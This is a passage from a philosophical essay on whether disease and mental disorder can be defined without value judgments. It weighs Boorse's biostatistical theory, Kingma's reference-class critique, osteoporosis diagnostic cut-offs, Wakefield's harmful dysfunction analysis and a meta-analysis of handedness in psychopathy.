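### Can a naturalist answer Kingma?

Naturalists, who think that disease is a matter of biological fact, have tried to supply the missing reason. Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposed a test based only on survival and reproduction. A natural class is acceptable if the feature its members share does not lower their chances of surviving or reproducing compared with what is typical of the species. Heavy drinking and diabetes fail this test, while age and sex are supposed to pass.

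Kingma (2012), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that men die younger than women in nearly all societies, so men would not be an acceptable class. We could count only large reductions in lifespan, but then people with colds would be an acceptable class, because a cold hardly shortens anyone's life. The very old and the newborn also have a higher risk of death, so they fail the test too. Wiśniewski had said that the passage of time does not itself cause the weakness of old age. Kingma answered that glucose in the urine does not itself cause the harm of diabetes, so by the same reasoning people with glucose in their urine would be an acceptable class, and diabetes would be normal among them. This seems decisive against Wiśniewski's test, though it does not prove that every possible test will fail.

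Later replies question whether Boorse needs a test. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, argues that critics who object to circularity expect too much of a theory's method. Werkhoven also argues that naturalists can deny that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology, and that we can choose between rival theories without relying on values. *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* (2020) similarly argues that naturalists can defend their choice of reference classes and goals without circular or arbitrary reasoning.

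This defence has some merit. Chemists could pick out samples of gold long before they knew what gold was, and they used those samples to test their theories about it. We can likewise start a theory of disease from clear cases, such as liver failure, and come to trust it if it explains thousands of others. Boorse's theory does explain a lot, including why colour blindness is a disease and the inability to smell carbon monoxide is not, although Boorse thinks the second probably kills more people. But the defence works best when nearly everyone agrees about the starting cases. People disagree about Ruth, and if we choose reference classes to match current medical opinion, we will also copy any prejudice in that opinion.

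### What doctors do with bones

Boorse answered in 2014 that rival concepts of health exist only in the minds of philosophers. He thought clinicians use the reference classes he describes. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, checked this claim against the medical literature on osteoporosis, a condition that makes bones weak and easy to break.

Bones lose mineral with age, so an eighty-year-old woman may have weak bones that are typical for her age. If so, she is healthy by Boorse's definition. But in 1994 the World Health Organization decided that a woman has osteoporosis if her bone mineral density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for young women. In 2007 it applied the same standard to men aged fifty and over, so an elderly man's diagnosis depends on how his bone density compares with that of white American women in their twenties.

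Doctors chose this standard to predict fractures. Men and women with the same measured density have about the same fracture risk, but men usually have more bone to begin with. If doctors compared men with other men, they would diagnose men at a lower risk than women. Many doctors thought it unreasonable to give different diagnoses to people who faced the same danger. Binney calls this an ethical intuition and argues that it overrode the wish to compare like with like. The World Health Organization even considered setting the line two standard deviations above the average density of people who had already had fractures.

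Boorse knew about the older women. He suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right standard for everyone, and he thought biologists could test this. But he saw that it would make the menopause pathological. It also does not explain why doctors compare men with women. A naturalist could say instead that a high risk of fracture is not itself a disease, and Boorse does think that clinicians confuse diseases with risk factors. Binney replies that doctors measure bone density in people without symptoms only to prevent fractures, so it is hard to separate diagnosing a disease from estimating a risk. Boorse also offered his theory as an account of how medicine uses the word "disease". He can set aside a few medical habits as confusions, but each one he sets aside weakens that account.

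Binney (2024) reports in *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* that physicians who look for low bone density in children consider puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex. He argues that they adjust their reference classes using what they already know about which children are healthy, which is the circularity Kingma described.

The adjustments can change many diagnoses. *The Prevalence of Reduced Bone Mineral Density* (2025) covers 148 children with hormonal disorders, many of them short. One type of scan showed low bone mass for age in 51 of them, but in only 17 after the researchers adjusted the scores for height. Adjusting for height had a smaller effect among the 103 young patients in *Pediatric densitometry* (2025). It changed the diagnosis in 7 per cent of them, with 5 per cent no longer classed as having low density and 2 per cent newly classed as having it.

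A naturalist can explain these changes without conceding much. The scanner measures the amount of mineral per square centimetre of the image, so small bones tend to look less dense than they are. Adjusting for height may just correct the measurement. This fits Hausman's reading of the theory, which says we should compare how well parts work and use raw measurements only as a guide to that. But a hormonal disorder can make a child short and also weaken her bones. If her doctor compares her with other short children, he may miss the weakness. To decide whether to adjust for height, he has to judge whether her shortness is normal variation or part of a disorder.

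Evidence may help to settle the choice of reference class in the case of race. Boorse wrote in 1977 that some contexts, perhaps even medicine, would require separate reference classes for different races, and the International Society for Clinical Densitometry currently recommends adjusting children's scores by race. *Rethinking race-based interpretation in pediatric densitometry* (2026) reviews 54 studies of healthy American children. Half the studies found statistically significant racial differences in bone density, but the differences often shrank or disappeared in studies that accounted for height, lean mass and puberty. If a difference disappears in this way, it is hard to argue that the races have different functional designs. So facts can count against a proposed reference class, even if they don't identify the right one.

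### Where to draw the line

Boorse also has to say how far below average a person must fall to have a disease. With the cut-off at 30, Anna has a disease. If we move it to 25, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, she is healthy. In a population of a million women whose scores follow a bell curve, about 23,000 score below 30 and about 6,000 score below 25, so the change would reclassify about 17,000 women as healthy without any change in their condition.

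Boorse accepted that we can only choose the distance by convention, but he thought this rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, describes such a case. A healthy heart pumps out about 60 per cent of its blood with each beat. After a heart attack, one man's heart still pumps out about 50 per cent, which is in the normal range, but a few years later, at seventy, he is down to 20 per cent and struggling for breath. No sensible cut-off would count him as healthy. But shyness and sadness seem to vary by small steps, so many people will fall just on either side of any line we draw.

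Measuring disease by rarity creates another problem. Suppose the women's scores were so close together that the standard deviation was 2. The cut-off would then be 46, and a woman who scored 45 would have a disease although she functioned almost as well as average. Schwartz points out that some ways of functioning worse than normal are rare but not pathological, and that some diseases, such as hay fever, are common. Hausman answers that we should use statistics only to find the middle of the range, which shows what adequate functioning is, and then ask how much worse a person functions, not how many people function as badly. The woman who scored 45 would then be healthy, and Anna would probably still have a disease.

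This is an improvement, but it leaves open "how much worse", and the natural way to decide is by the consequences. The people who defined osteoporosis did this openly. According to Binney, they chose a cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations as a compromise between missing too many future fractures and alarming too many women who would never have one. The cutoff classed 30 per cent of postmenopausal women as diseased, roughly the proportion who would have such a fracture in their lifetime. In a note to his 1977 paper, Boorse considered the suggestion that our values lead us to tolerate more abnormality in some functions than in others. If so, he wrote, perhaps even the absence of disease is value-laden "in this minimal way". Alternatively, we could keep the concept free of values and say that doctors treat some normal conditions because people want them to.

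### Low fitness without a broken part

How much a part contributes to survival and reproduction depends on its owner's surroundings. Wakefield therefore objects that lowered fitness in today's environment need not mean that any mechanism has failed. In a passage that Schwartz quotes, Wakefield says a dysfunction exists when internal mechanisms cannot function in the environments "for which they were designed", meaning designed by natural selection. A very strong appetite, for example, would help a man through a famine but shorten his life in a town full of cheap food. If a man in that town is harmed much more by his appetite than other men are by theirs, Boorse's theory seems to imply that he has a disease. Wakefield can say that the appetite works as it should and that the harm comes from the man's surroundings.

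Boorse can partly answer this objection. He says that we classify types of condition as diseases without reference to a particular environment, so short sight remains a disease even when it keeps a man out of the army. Hausman adds that we should judge how well a body part functions in benchmark environments, which are common environments where the part is used and the species has maintained its population. This excludes total darkness as a test of the eyes and places without vitamin C, but it does not clearly exclude modern towns, where many people live and raise children.

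The same gap could harm Ruth. Suppose people in her town refuse to employ or marry women who keep to themselves. Ruth becomes poorer than other women and less likely to have children. Measured by its results, her small appetite for company now contributes much less to survival and reproduction than theirs does. The theory may then count it as a disease without anyone making a value judgment, even though the town's disapproval is one of the causes of those results.

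Wiśniewski noticed a similar difficulty when he wrote about reference classes. Racial persecution shortens lives, but he set it aside because people create it and it has nothing to do with medicine. That seems right, but people also create air pollution, and Boorse wants to count the lung irritation it causes as a disease. He needs a principle that excludes persecution and keeps pollution. One candidate is that pollution damages the lungs themselves, whereas Ruth's neighbours have not damaged anything in her. To use this principle, though, we would have to recognise damage without first looking at how long people live or how many children they have.

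### Where disapproval could enter

People can make value judgments without disapproving of anyone. The doctors who chose a reference class for osteoporosis cared about preventing broken hips, but none of them disapproved of people with thin bones. So the bone cases support Kingma's claim that values influence the choice of reference class, but they do not show that disapproval influenced it.

Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, uses Kingma's later distinction between three levels at which values can enter a theory of disease: the meaning of "disease", the way we spell out "dysfunction", and our reasons for spelling it out that way. Boorse keeps values out of the first level by defining disease as reduced function. His choices of reference class, cut-off and environment belong to the other two levels. Thorell thinks a scientific theory of health can be reasonable even if values enter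 into how we justify such choices.

For bones, this may do little harm, because anyone can count fractures and see whether a choice was useful. There is no similar check in Ruth's case. A committee might have to decide whether solitary people form a class of their own and how little desire for company is too little. Unless biology answers these questions, the members are likely to rely on their own sense of how much company a person ought to want. Disapproval could also affect Ruth's score before anyone compares it with a cut-off. Physiologists can measure insulin in the blood, but a score for sociability would probably come from a questionnaire or from someone who knows her. If her relatives fill in the questionnaire, their shame may affect their answers.

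The verdict on Anna is more secure. Apart from people who share her fear, it is hard to think of a group whose members typically expect to collapse at the front door every evening. The verdict could still change with the cut-off, but it does not depend on whether anyone approves of staying at home.

The theory also gives people like Ruth some protection, because it applies the same rule to everyone in a reference class. Once her relatives have fixed the class, the cut-off and the environment, they have to accept the results for other people too. If Ruth's desire for company is low enough to be a disease, then an equally low desire is also a disease in a woman her age who lives alone to pray, even if the relatives revere her for it.

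## Does asking what evolution designed the mind to do work better? Wakefield's dysfunction test

Boorse judges a part of the body or mind by what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction, whereas Wakefield judges it by its evolutionary past. In Wakefield's 1992 harmful dysfunction analysis, a disorder is a condition that harms a person by her culture's standards and that occurs because some internal mechanism cannot perform its natural function. The harm requirement openly relies on social values, but Wakefield intends the dysfunction requirement to be purely factual, so that Ruth's relatives cannot give her a dysfunction merely by being ashamed of her.

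### What natural selection favoured a mechanism for

For Wakefield, a natural function is an effect that helps to explain, through evolution, why a mechanism exists and has the structure it has. Philosophers call this a selected effect. For the heart, the explanation goes roughly like this:

1. The hearts of our distant ancestors pumped blood, and they also made a thumping noise.
2. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which inherited similar hearts. The noise made no difference.
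3. Hearts therefore exist in their present form because earlier hearts pumped blood, and not because they thumped.

The heart's function is to pump, so a heart that cannot pump has a dysfunction. Richters and Hinshaw (1999), in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry*, compare this reasoning with the way we explain a pen. People also use pens to scratch themselves and prop doors open, but those uses don't explain why pens have the shape they do. Nobody designed the heart, but Wakefield and his critics use "design" as shorthand for the results of natural selection, which has no purposes.

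The same reasoning can apply to fear. If frightened animals escaped from predators and passed on their capacity for fear, one function of fear is to get us away from danger. Cosmides and Tooby (1999) support Wakefield here in *Toward an Evolutionary Taxonomy of Treatable Conditions*. They argue that natural selection organised each of our mechanisms to solve a particular problem under ancestral conditions, and that this problem is the standard for judging whether the mechanism is dysfunctional.

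Wakefield's appeal to evolutionary history avoids several of Boorse's difficulties. Boorse needed an independent reason not to compare Anna only with other women who are afraid to leave home. Wakefield can say that these women inherited their capacity for fear from the same ancestors as everyone else, so the capacity has the same function in them. A hostile town also cannot give Ruth a dysfunction, as it seemed able to on Boorse's theory, because it cannot change how natural selection acted on her ancestors.

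Kingma's example of sickle-cell anaemia is also less troublesome for Wakefield. Natural selection maintains the sickle-cell gene because one copy protects against malaria, but two copies deform the red blood cells so that they carry oxygen badly and block small vessels. Nothing in the gene's history makes these effects a function of red blood cells, so Wakefield can count the anaemia as a disorder.

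### Recognising a failure without seeing the mechanism

If a dysfunction is a failure to do what natural selection favoured, it may seem puzzling that people recognised blindness as a disorder thousands of years before Darwin. Wakefield answers with a view he calls black box essentialism, which draws on the idea about words like "water" and "gold" that Pickard used to defend Szasz. Wakefield argues that people start from obvious examples of function, such as sight, and count anything with the same underlying nature as a function, even if they don't know what that nature is. Biologists later discovered that this nature is natural selection.

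We can therefore identify a function, and its failure, before we know the mechanism. A farmer in ancient Greece whose ox went blind knew that its eyes were for seeing and no longer worked, although he knew nothing about retinas. Similarly, Anna's alarm goes off when there is no danger, and Wakefield can count this as evidence that something has failed even if no brain scan shows a fault. This argument answers Szasz better than pointing out that migraine has no visible lesion either, because it explains what doctors are looking for when they look for a lesion.

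But the farmer had an easy case. It is hard to believe that eyes produce sight by accident, and blindness in an ox is easy to detect because the animal walks into things. Fear is somewhat harder to judge because it is useful only some of the time. Ruth's taste for solitude is harder still. To say that her sociability has failed, we would have to know what it was supposed to do, and we have no comparably clear sign of failure.

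Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, finds three separate claims in Wakefield's position. Fagerberg was reviewing *Defining Mental Disorder*, a 2021 book (not the 2011 essay of the same name) in which philosophers criticise Wakefield and he replies to each of them. The claims are:

- People call a condition a disorder when they think that something has gone wrong inside a person and that this is bad.
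- People think of a function as anything that has the same underlying nature as clear examples such as sight.
- As a matter of scientific fact, that underlying nature is natural selection.

Fagerberg finds the claim about disorder so modest that it is hard to deny. It is also hard to refute, because if a psychiatrist calls a healthy man disordered, Wakefield can say that she shares the ordinary concept but has her facts wrong. By the same reasoning, Ruth's relatives use the word "disorder" correctly, since they think that something has gone wrong inside her and that it is bad. To show that they are mistaken about her, Wakefield needs the claim about natural selection.

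Fagerberg has more doubts about that claim. Philosophers usually say that a kind has an essence when some underlying property explains why its members share many other properties, as the structure of water explains why it boils and freezes as it does. It is not clear that functions share such a cluster of properties. Fagerberg also asks why Wakefield treats function as a black box but not disorder itself. In *Naturalism and dysfunction*, a chapter of the same book, Thornton questions whether evolutionary biology can fully account for a notion like dysfunction, which seems to involve a standard that something fails to meet.

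These are reasonable doubts about Wakefield's philosophy of language, but he could give up much of it and still keep the test. Some philosophers define functions as selected effects because modern biologists use the word that way, without saying anything about what Aristotle meant. We could adopt their definition and apply it to Anna. The test would then depend on whether we can find out what natural selection favoured.

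### Grief and depression, illiteracy and dyslexia

Suppose a man's wife died last month. He sleeps badly, cries every day and takes no interest in his work. His neighbour has the same symptoms, but nothing bad has happened to him. A doctor who only counted symptoms would give both men the same diagnosis. On Wakefield's view, the widower's capacity to respond to loss is probably doing what it evolved to do, so he is grieving and has no disorder. The neighbour's response seems to have started without a loss, which suggests a dysfunction.

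The widower could develop a disorder later. If he still cannot get out of bed after five years, we might infer that his response to loss has failed to end when it should. Wakefield reasoned similarly about post-traumatic stress disorder, a lasting reaction to a terrifying event. In a passage quoted in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995), he inferred a dysfunction because people's coping mechanisms often fail to restore their balance even years after the danger has gone.

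Wakefield's test improves on the American manual's exemption for culturally approved responses to loss. One culture may approve of two weeks of mourning and another of two years, but if Wakefield is right, their approval has no bearing on whether a man's response to loss is working. To apply the test, however, a doctor has to know how long a working response lasts, and nobody has a record of how long our ancestors mourned. If she relies on how long people around her usually mourn, she is using Boorse's method. Relying on how long they think a decent man should mourn would bring back the standard that Wakefield wanted to avoid.

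The test can be applied even to reading, a skill too recent to have evolved. Imagined side by side, two men cannot read a newspaper, one because he never went to school and the other because he still cannot connect letters with sounds after ten years of good teaching. Natural selection never produced an organ for reading, but learning to read depends on older capacities, such as seeing fine shapes and telling speech sounds apart. If one of these has failed in the second man, he has a dysfunction, whereas the first man simply hasn't been taught. The test therefore explains why a teacher might help the first man but send the second to a specialist.

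Suppose instead that all of the second man's older capacities work as they should, and he just has an unusual brain that is bad at reading. He would suffer as much as before, but Wakefield would have to say that he has no disorder. This may be correct, but it means that we cannot tell whether someone has a disorder from how badly he reads, even after ten years of lessons.

### Is disorder more like "lake"?

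Lilienfeld and Marino doubt that any test can do what Wakefield wants. They argue that disorder is the type of concept that the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch described in the 1970s. Such a concept has no set of features that all its members share. People decide whether something belongs by comparing it with a prototype, an ideal example. *Essentialism Revisited* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1999) likens the concept of disorder to that of a lake. Lakes are real and we learn the concept by seeing them, but no natural line separates a large pond from a small lake. People draw one partly by size and partly by what they want to do, such as sail a big boat.

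Lilienfeld and Marino suggest that our prototype for disorder is a "diseased person", built up from a lifetime of meeting, reading about and watching people who need treatment. Anna resembles this prototype fairly closely, and a woman with mild stage fright resembles it less. At some point people stop using the word "disorder", but no scientific discovery could determine where they should stop. Lilienfeld and Marino conclude that "Is this condition a disorder?" often has no answer. They recommend asking instead who should get treatment, a decision that inevitably depends partly on our values.

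Wakefield replied in 1999 with twelve thought experiments. According to Lilienfeld and Marino, he argued that depression looks like grief and dyslexia looks like illiteracy, so people who judged by resemblance would put each pair in the same category. Yet people usually regard only depression and dyslexia as disorders. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that resemblance can involve hidden features as well as visible ones. They say the prototype centres on a vague belief that something is wrong with the body or mind and needs fixing. People have this belief about dyslexia but not about a lack of schooling.

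This reply saves the prototype theory by bringing it close to Wakefield's first claim. Both sides now agree that people call a condition a disorder largely because they think something has gone wrong. They disagree about whether that thought always stems from a failure of an evolved function. Lilienfeld and Marino say that people can also think something has gone wrong when a mechanism is responding to a threat just as it evolved to do.

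They may be right about how people think. In a 1979 survey they cite, physicians, other academics and students mostly counted a condition as a disease if doctors were important in diagnosing and treating it. But the prototype would be poor protection against disapproval. As Lilienfeld and Marino point out, people also form it by seeing those whom others have labelled as diseased. If doctors start treating solitary women, the prototype will gradually include some of Ruth's features, and then she will resemble it. Wakefield's account at least lets us say that everyone who makes this comparison is wrong.

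Fuzzy borders are also less of a problem than they seem. A biologist can't say exactly how weak a heart must be before it fails, but can still tell when one has stopped. So Lilienfeld and Marino need to show that the idea of an evolved function doesn't help even in clear cases, and they give two arguments for this.

### Abilities that evolution did not aim at

Lilienfeld and Marino's first argument is that some disorders impair abilities that evolved only as by-products. Wakefield can accommodate features that changed use, such as feathers, which may have first kept birds warm and only later helped them fly, by counting later selection as well as earlier. Music, arithmetic and drawing are harder for him to accommodate because they have probably never made much difference to how many children people had. They seem to be side effects of more general abilities. Neurologists nevertheless recognise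 amusia and acalculia, the loss of musical ability and of the ability to calculate, as disorders. If no mechanism evolved for arithmetic, it is hard to see which function has failed in acalculia.

Lilienfeld and Marino show that if we repair Wakefield's test by counting anything our minds have come to do as a function, social disapproval could again make someone count as disordered. Religious belief, for example, may be a by-product that most minds have come to produce. It would then count as a function, and an atheist whose neighbours persecute her would have a disorder, because she would lack that function and suffer harm from lacking it.

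Wakefield has a better answer in the wording of his definition, under which a disorder *results from* the inability of some mechanism to perform its natural function. Suppose a woman has a stroke and can no longer add. The damaged tissue did not evolve for addition, but it presumably evolved for something, such as keeping track of quantities or holding items in memory. If it can no longer do that, and she can't add as a result, she satisfies the definition. Lilienfeld and Marino consider a version of this answer and reject it because natural selection did not favour these brain systems for calculation. But the definition requires only that her trouble with addition result from the failure of some older ability that was selected for. If a careful examination found no such failure, Wakefield would have to say that the woman has lost a useful skill but has no disorder.

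### How much fear is the right amount?

Wakefield accepts that a dysfunction need not be a complete breakdown and can consist in being too far from the level that natural selection favoured. Lilienfeld and Marino's second argument is that there is rarely a single such level. People differ in almost every trait, and the level that is best for one person may not be best for another. Using the average as the standard would conflict with Wakefield's own criticism of statistical definitions of disorder. If most people in a town responded badly to an earthquake, that would not make their response healthy.

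In a passage that Richters and Hinshaw quote, Wakefield says that natural selection favoured a certain range of fear, so that fear is roughly proportional to the danger. Fear that is proportional to the danger can still look excessive. The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares fear to a smoke detector. Suppose that a moment of panic uses up 1 unit of an animal's effort, and that failing to panic when a predator is near does harm equivalent to 100 units. If the chance of a predator is *p*, staying calm does 100*p* units of harm on average, so panic is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than 0.01. An animal whose fear works properly could then panic at a rustle that is harmless 98 times out of 100.

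We can therefore infer very little about Anna from one false alarm, but more from ten years of them, because a fear mechanism should presumably learn from about 3,650 evenings on which nothing terrible happened. However, Anna turns back at the door every time, so she has never found out what would have happened outside. She may learn from her relief that turning back kept her safe. Her ability to learn from experience could be working well and still keep her at home.

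Variation between people supports Ruth's case more clearly. If natural selection left people wanting widely different amounts of company, there is no reason to treat the average amount as what she was supposed to want.

### Hearts and minds

Richters and Hinshaw think learning creates a general problem for Wakefield, because he treats the mind too much like the heart. The heart has what they call a closed design. Genes determine how it pumps, and it cannot take up a new task when circumstances change. Even the immune system learns to recognise millions of invaders by a fixed procedure. The higher parts of the brain have a more open design. Natural selection gave us brains that reorganise themselves in response to experience, because the problems our ancestors faced changed too quickly for fixed solutions.

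Richters and Hinshaw argue that a mechanism's function is defined by whatever shaped it. Natural selection alone shaped the heart, but natural selection and a person's own experience both shaped her habits of trust or fear. On their view, the natural functions of an open mechanism may therefore differ from person to person, and we cannot identify them from evolutionary history alone. Wakefield had written that a mechanism's designed function stays the same in every environment because past facts determine it. Richters and Hinshaw agree that past facts determine it, but they include facts about the person's own past.

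They conclude that inherited deficits in what the brain evolved to do are dysfunctions, and so are later deficits in its closed parts. But a later problem in an open part may just be what a normal brain does after abnormal experiences. They think many widely accepted mental disorders have forms that arise this way.

The philosopher Justin Garson raises a related challenge in the 2021 book, based on developmental plasticity, an organism's capacity to develop differently in different early conditions. Suppose a girl grows up in a violent home and becomes easily frightened. If developing this way helped our ancestors' children when they were in danger, nothing in her has failed. She then moves to a quiet town, where she is frightened all the time. She suffers, and a clinician would probably diagnose an anxiety disorder, but her trouble comes from the difference between the home that shaped her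 and the town where she lives.

Wakefield does not have to accept that experience creates new natural functions. He can say that learning is a mechanism with a function, and that a person who has learned something unfortunate in the normal way has no dysfunction. He would then have to say that she has no disorder either. In a reply that Fagerberg quotes, he accepts this and predicts that when people discover that a supposed disorder involves no dysfunction, they will tend to stop calling it a disorder.

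Whether people do this is a question for experiments. Anna's case is awkward for Wakefield's test. She may have fainted once on a crowded bus, learned to fear going out, and never had a chance to unlearn it. If so, neither she nor Ruth would have a disorder by his test, although Anna is desperate to go out and would benefit from treatment. Wakefield can agree that she should have treatment, since doctors also help people who have no disorder. But most people see a clear difference between Anna and Ruth, and their case would no longer be an example of the line he wants to draw.

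Philip Gerrans, another contributor to the book, questions whether we should talk about failures of "mental mechanisms" at all. According to Fagerberg, he thinks we should look more closely at the functions of neural and molecular mechanisms. If a man's brain system for marking events as important marked nearly everything, he might find a message to himself in every passing number plate. A neuroscientist might explain his delusions by measuring the system's chemical signals, without asking what delusions or beliefs are for.

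Wakefield called his reply "Are Cognitive Neuroscience and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Competitors or Allies?", and there is a good case for "allies". Measurements of the man's brain can show that its signals are stronger than other people's but not, on their own, that they are too strong, because a very observant detective might have strong signals too. To judge that, the neuroscientist needs to know what the system is supposed to do. This may be easier to discover for a particular brain circuit than for "belief" or "sociability", because she can compare the circuit with similar ones in other animals and see what happens when it stops working. Gerrans's proposal could therefore make Wakefield's test easier to apply.

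### Failure or strategy?

Garson uses "madness as dysfunction" for the habit of assuming that a disturbed mind is a broken one. He contrasts it with "madness as strategy", the idea that a condition may serve a purpose. The contrast matters under Wakefield's test, which implies that a condition doing what it evolved to do is not a disorder, however strange or unpleasant it is.

Lilienfeld and Marino argue that many conditions people agree to call disorders are adaptive reactions to danger or loss. Someone who takes this view of depression might say that low mood stops us from wasting effort on a goal we can no longer reach. For example, a woman whose business is failing loses interest in it, stays in bed and broods, and after some months gives it up and finds a job. On a dysfunction account, the same months in bed show that whatever regulates her mood has broken down. On a third account, her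 mood regulation works normally but modern life keeps triggering low mood, as it might if she spent every evening comparing herself with richer strangers.

These accounts make somewhat different predictions. If low mood evolved to make people give up hopeless goals, it should mostly begin when a goal becomes hopeless and lift when the person gives it up. Episodes that begin without any setback, or that continue long after the woman has found a better job, fit the dysfunction account better. Different accounts could be right for different people with the diagnosis, just as a cough can clear the throat or go on uselessly for weeks. It is easy to invent a benefit for almost any condition, so a plausible story about our ancestors should not count for much until someone has tested it.

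Psychopathy is a more striking case because the objections to it come from other people. A psychopath is, roughly, someone callous, manipulative, impulsive and antisocial. Most clinicians regard this as a disorder, but some evolutionary psychologists think it is a strategy for exploiting others. A lone cheat does well in a village where nearly everyone is trusting, but cheating gains little once half the villagers are cheats and nobody trusts anyone. Natural selection could therefore keep such a trait in the population as long as it stayed rare, a process biologists call negative frequency-dependent selection.

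If the strategy account is correct, Wakefield's test implies that psychopaths have no disorder, even though they do great harm and almost everyone disapproves of them. This counts in the test's favor as a way of separating disorder from disapproval, since it could find no disorder in people who are widely disliked. But it is hard to find out whether the account is correct.

### A test using handedness

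Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, used handedness to test the question. They reasoned that many mental disorders begin when something disturbs brain development before or soon after birth. Such disturbances are hard to observe directly, but they also seem to make people slightly more likely to be left-handed, mixed-handed or ambidextrous. Genes and family environment explain little of the variation in handedness, and non-right-handedness is related to low birth weight, difficult births and stress in pregnancy. People with schizophrenia are more often non-right-handed than healthy people. If psychopathy is a disorder, psychopaths should also be non-right-handed more often than healthy people.

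Their meta-analysis combined 16 separate comparisons, covering 1,818 people, from 25 reports found through a July 2016 search of six databases and through other sources. Each study had to use a validated measure of psychopathy and include at least ten people in each group. They expressed each difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning more non-right-handers among the psychopaths. As a benchmark, they cite a *d* of 0.24 for schizophrenia. A difference of that size would mean that if 10 per cent of healthy people were non-right-handed, about 15 per cent of people with schizophrenia would be.

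| Comparison | People (studies) | Disorder account predicts | Strategy account predicts | Result: *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High against low psychopathy in the community | 757 (7) | More non-right-handers | No difference | 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.26) |
| Psychopathic against other offenders | 966 (6) | No difference | Fewer non-right-handers | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) |
| Psychopathic against other mental health patients | 95 (3) | More non-right-handers | No difference | −0.10 (−0.80 to 0.61) |

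The predictions for offenders differ from the rest because many prisoners who are not psychopaths have mental illnesses or disturbed development. If psychopaths are healthy, they should be non-right-handed less often than other prisoners. The community result comes from an analysis that gave less weight to one very large study. Without this adjustment, *d* was 0.14, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.32.

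None of the three comparisons showed a clear difference. Pullman and colleagues conclude that the results gave some support to the strategy account and none to the disorder account. This is too generous to the strategy account, because the disorder account predicted no difference among the offenders, and none was found. Pullman and colleagues acknowledge that this result could fit the disorder account, depending on who else in the samples had a mental illness, which most of the original studies did not report.

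The community comparison is the cleanest, but its interval includes 0.24, so community members with high psychopathy scores could have as large an excess of non-right-handers as people with schizophrenia, and the meta-analysis might still have missed it. The interval for patients is so wide that it excludes almost nothing of interest. When a theory predicts no difference, small studies tend to produce results consistent with it whether or not it is true.

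Pullman and colleagues also looked separately at two sides of psychopathy among offenders. Non-right-handedness tended to be less common among those who scored high on callous and manipulative traits (*d* = −0.27), which many psychologists regard as the core of psychopathy, and more common among those who scored high on antisocial behaviour (*d* = 0.16). Both confidence intervals just reached zero. This pattern would fit the strategy account, but the result for callous traits depends on excluding as an outlier one study that contained 420 of the 626 offenders. With that study included, non-right-handedness was slightly more common among those who scored high on these traits (*d* = 0.10), so the pattern is weak evidence for the account.

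The best test would compare psychopaths who have no other mental illness with people who have a major one, but Pullman and colleagues found no study that did this. They cite studies in which 40 per cent of patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder wrote with the left hand, compared with 8 per cent of psychopathic offenders. That gap is large, but the figures come from different samples. Six of the 16 samples also included women, although the strategy account concerns men.

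Handedness is at best a noisy sign. *Handedness in schizophrenia and affective disorders*, a large comparison of several diagnoses, cites rates of non-right-handedness of about 7 per cent in people born singly and between 11 and 16 per cent in twins, though being a twin is not a mental disorder. Most left-handers have nothing wrong with them, so even a clear excess of left-handers among psychopaths would show only that disturbed development was more common in that group.

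Disturbed development does not by itself establish dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. A difficult birth might make a child left-handed but leave all his mental mechanisms in good order. A mechanism could also fail in someone whose early development was smooth, for instance because he inherited an extreme form of a trait. Pullman and colleagues say that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional, just as a bone can be too dense. Their question is therefore about psychopaths on average, and the answer would not settle whether a particular patient has a dysfunction.

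Besides handedness, they cite earlier studies which found that psychopaths had no more birth complications than other people, were no more likely than other offenders to harm their relatives, and tended to have more children. Brain scans show differences, but a brain following a different strategy would also look different. Together these findings give the strategy account some support. But Wakefield's test concerns the distant past, and the number of children a man has in a modern city is only weak evidence of what helped his ancestors.

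### What the gap in the evidence leaves open

Wakefield leans towards seeing a dysfunction in antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy. Richters and Hinshaw quote his reasoning that the capacities to deceive and to switch off empathy may have been useful to our ancestors, but that some people may inherit them in such strong forms that their personality is "incapable of adapting to social constraints". The traits then fail to do what natural selection favoured them for.

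This may be true, but it and the strategy account are rival hypotheses about what those traits were for. Wakefield's version matches what most people think of antisocial men. When the evidence doesn't favor either of two accounts of a function, it is tempting to choose the one that classes people we object to as disordered.

Ruth's relatives could use the same reasoning to argue that humans evolved in groups, so a woman who avoids company has a mind that cannot adapt to social life. But Wakefield's test lets Ruth ask which mechanism has failed and what it can no longer do. If she can tell when a friend is upset, enjoys a visit when one happens and knows how to keep a friendship going, the most obvious mechanisms seem to be working. Her relatives would have to claim that natural selection also favoured wanting a certain amount of company, and that she wants less than any working mind would.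 To support that claim, they would need evidence about the human past, which their shame does not provide.

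## Does requiring harm keep disapproval out or let it in?

Suppose Ruth's relatives found evidence that a mechanism that normally draws people to company has failed in her. Under Wakefield's analysis, she would have a disorder only if the failure also harmed her. She is content with her life, so the harm requirement seems to protect her from being judged disordered. But Wakefield judges harm by social values, and Ruth lives among people who disapprove of her, so their disapproval may influence whether she counts as harmed.

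### Why Wakefield adds harm

Wakefield thinks many dysfunctions are too trivial to call disorders. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, quotes one of his examples, a small red dot on Wakefield's own abdomen. The dot is a cherry angioma, a tiny overgrowth of capillaries. Wakefield says that a mechanism that should have joined the capillaries smoothly failed during development, but that the dot does him no harm and nobody would seriously consider it a medical disorder. An earlier example of his was fused toes.

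The clause also lets Wakefield say that the same dysfunction can be a disorder in one society and not in another. The man who still could not read after ten years of good teaching would have the same dysfunction in a society without writing, but it would not harm him there, so he would not have a disorder. Wakefield also uses the clause to defend American psychiatry's decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder.

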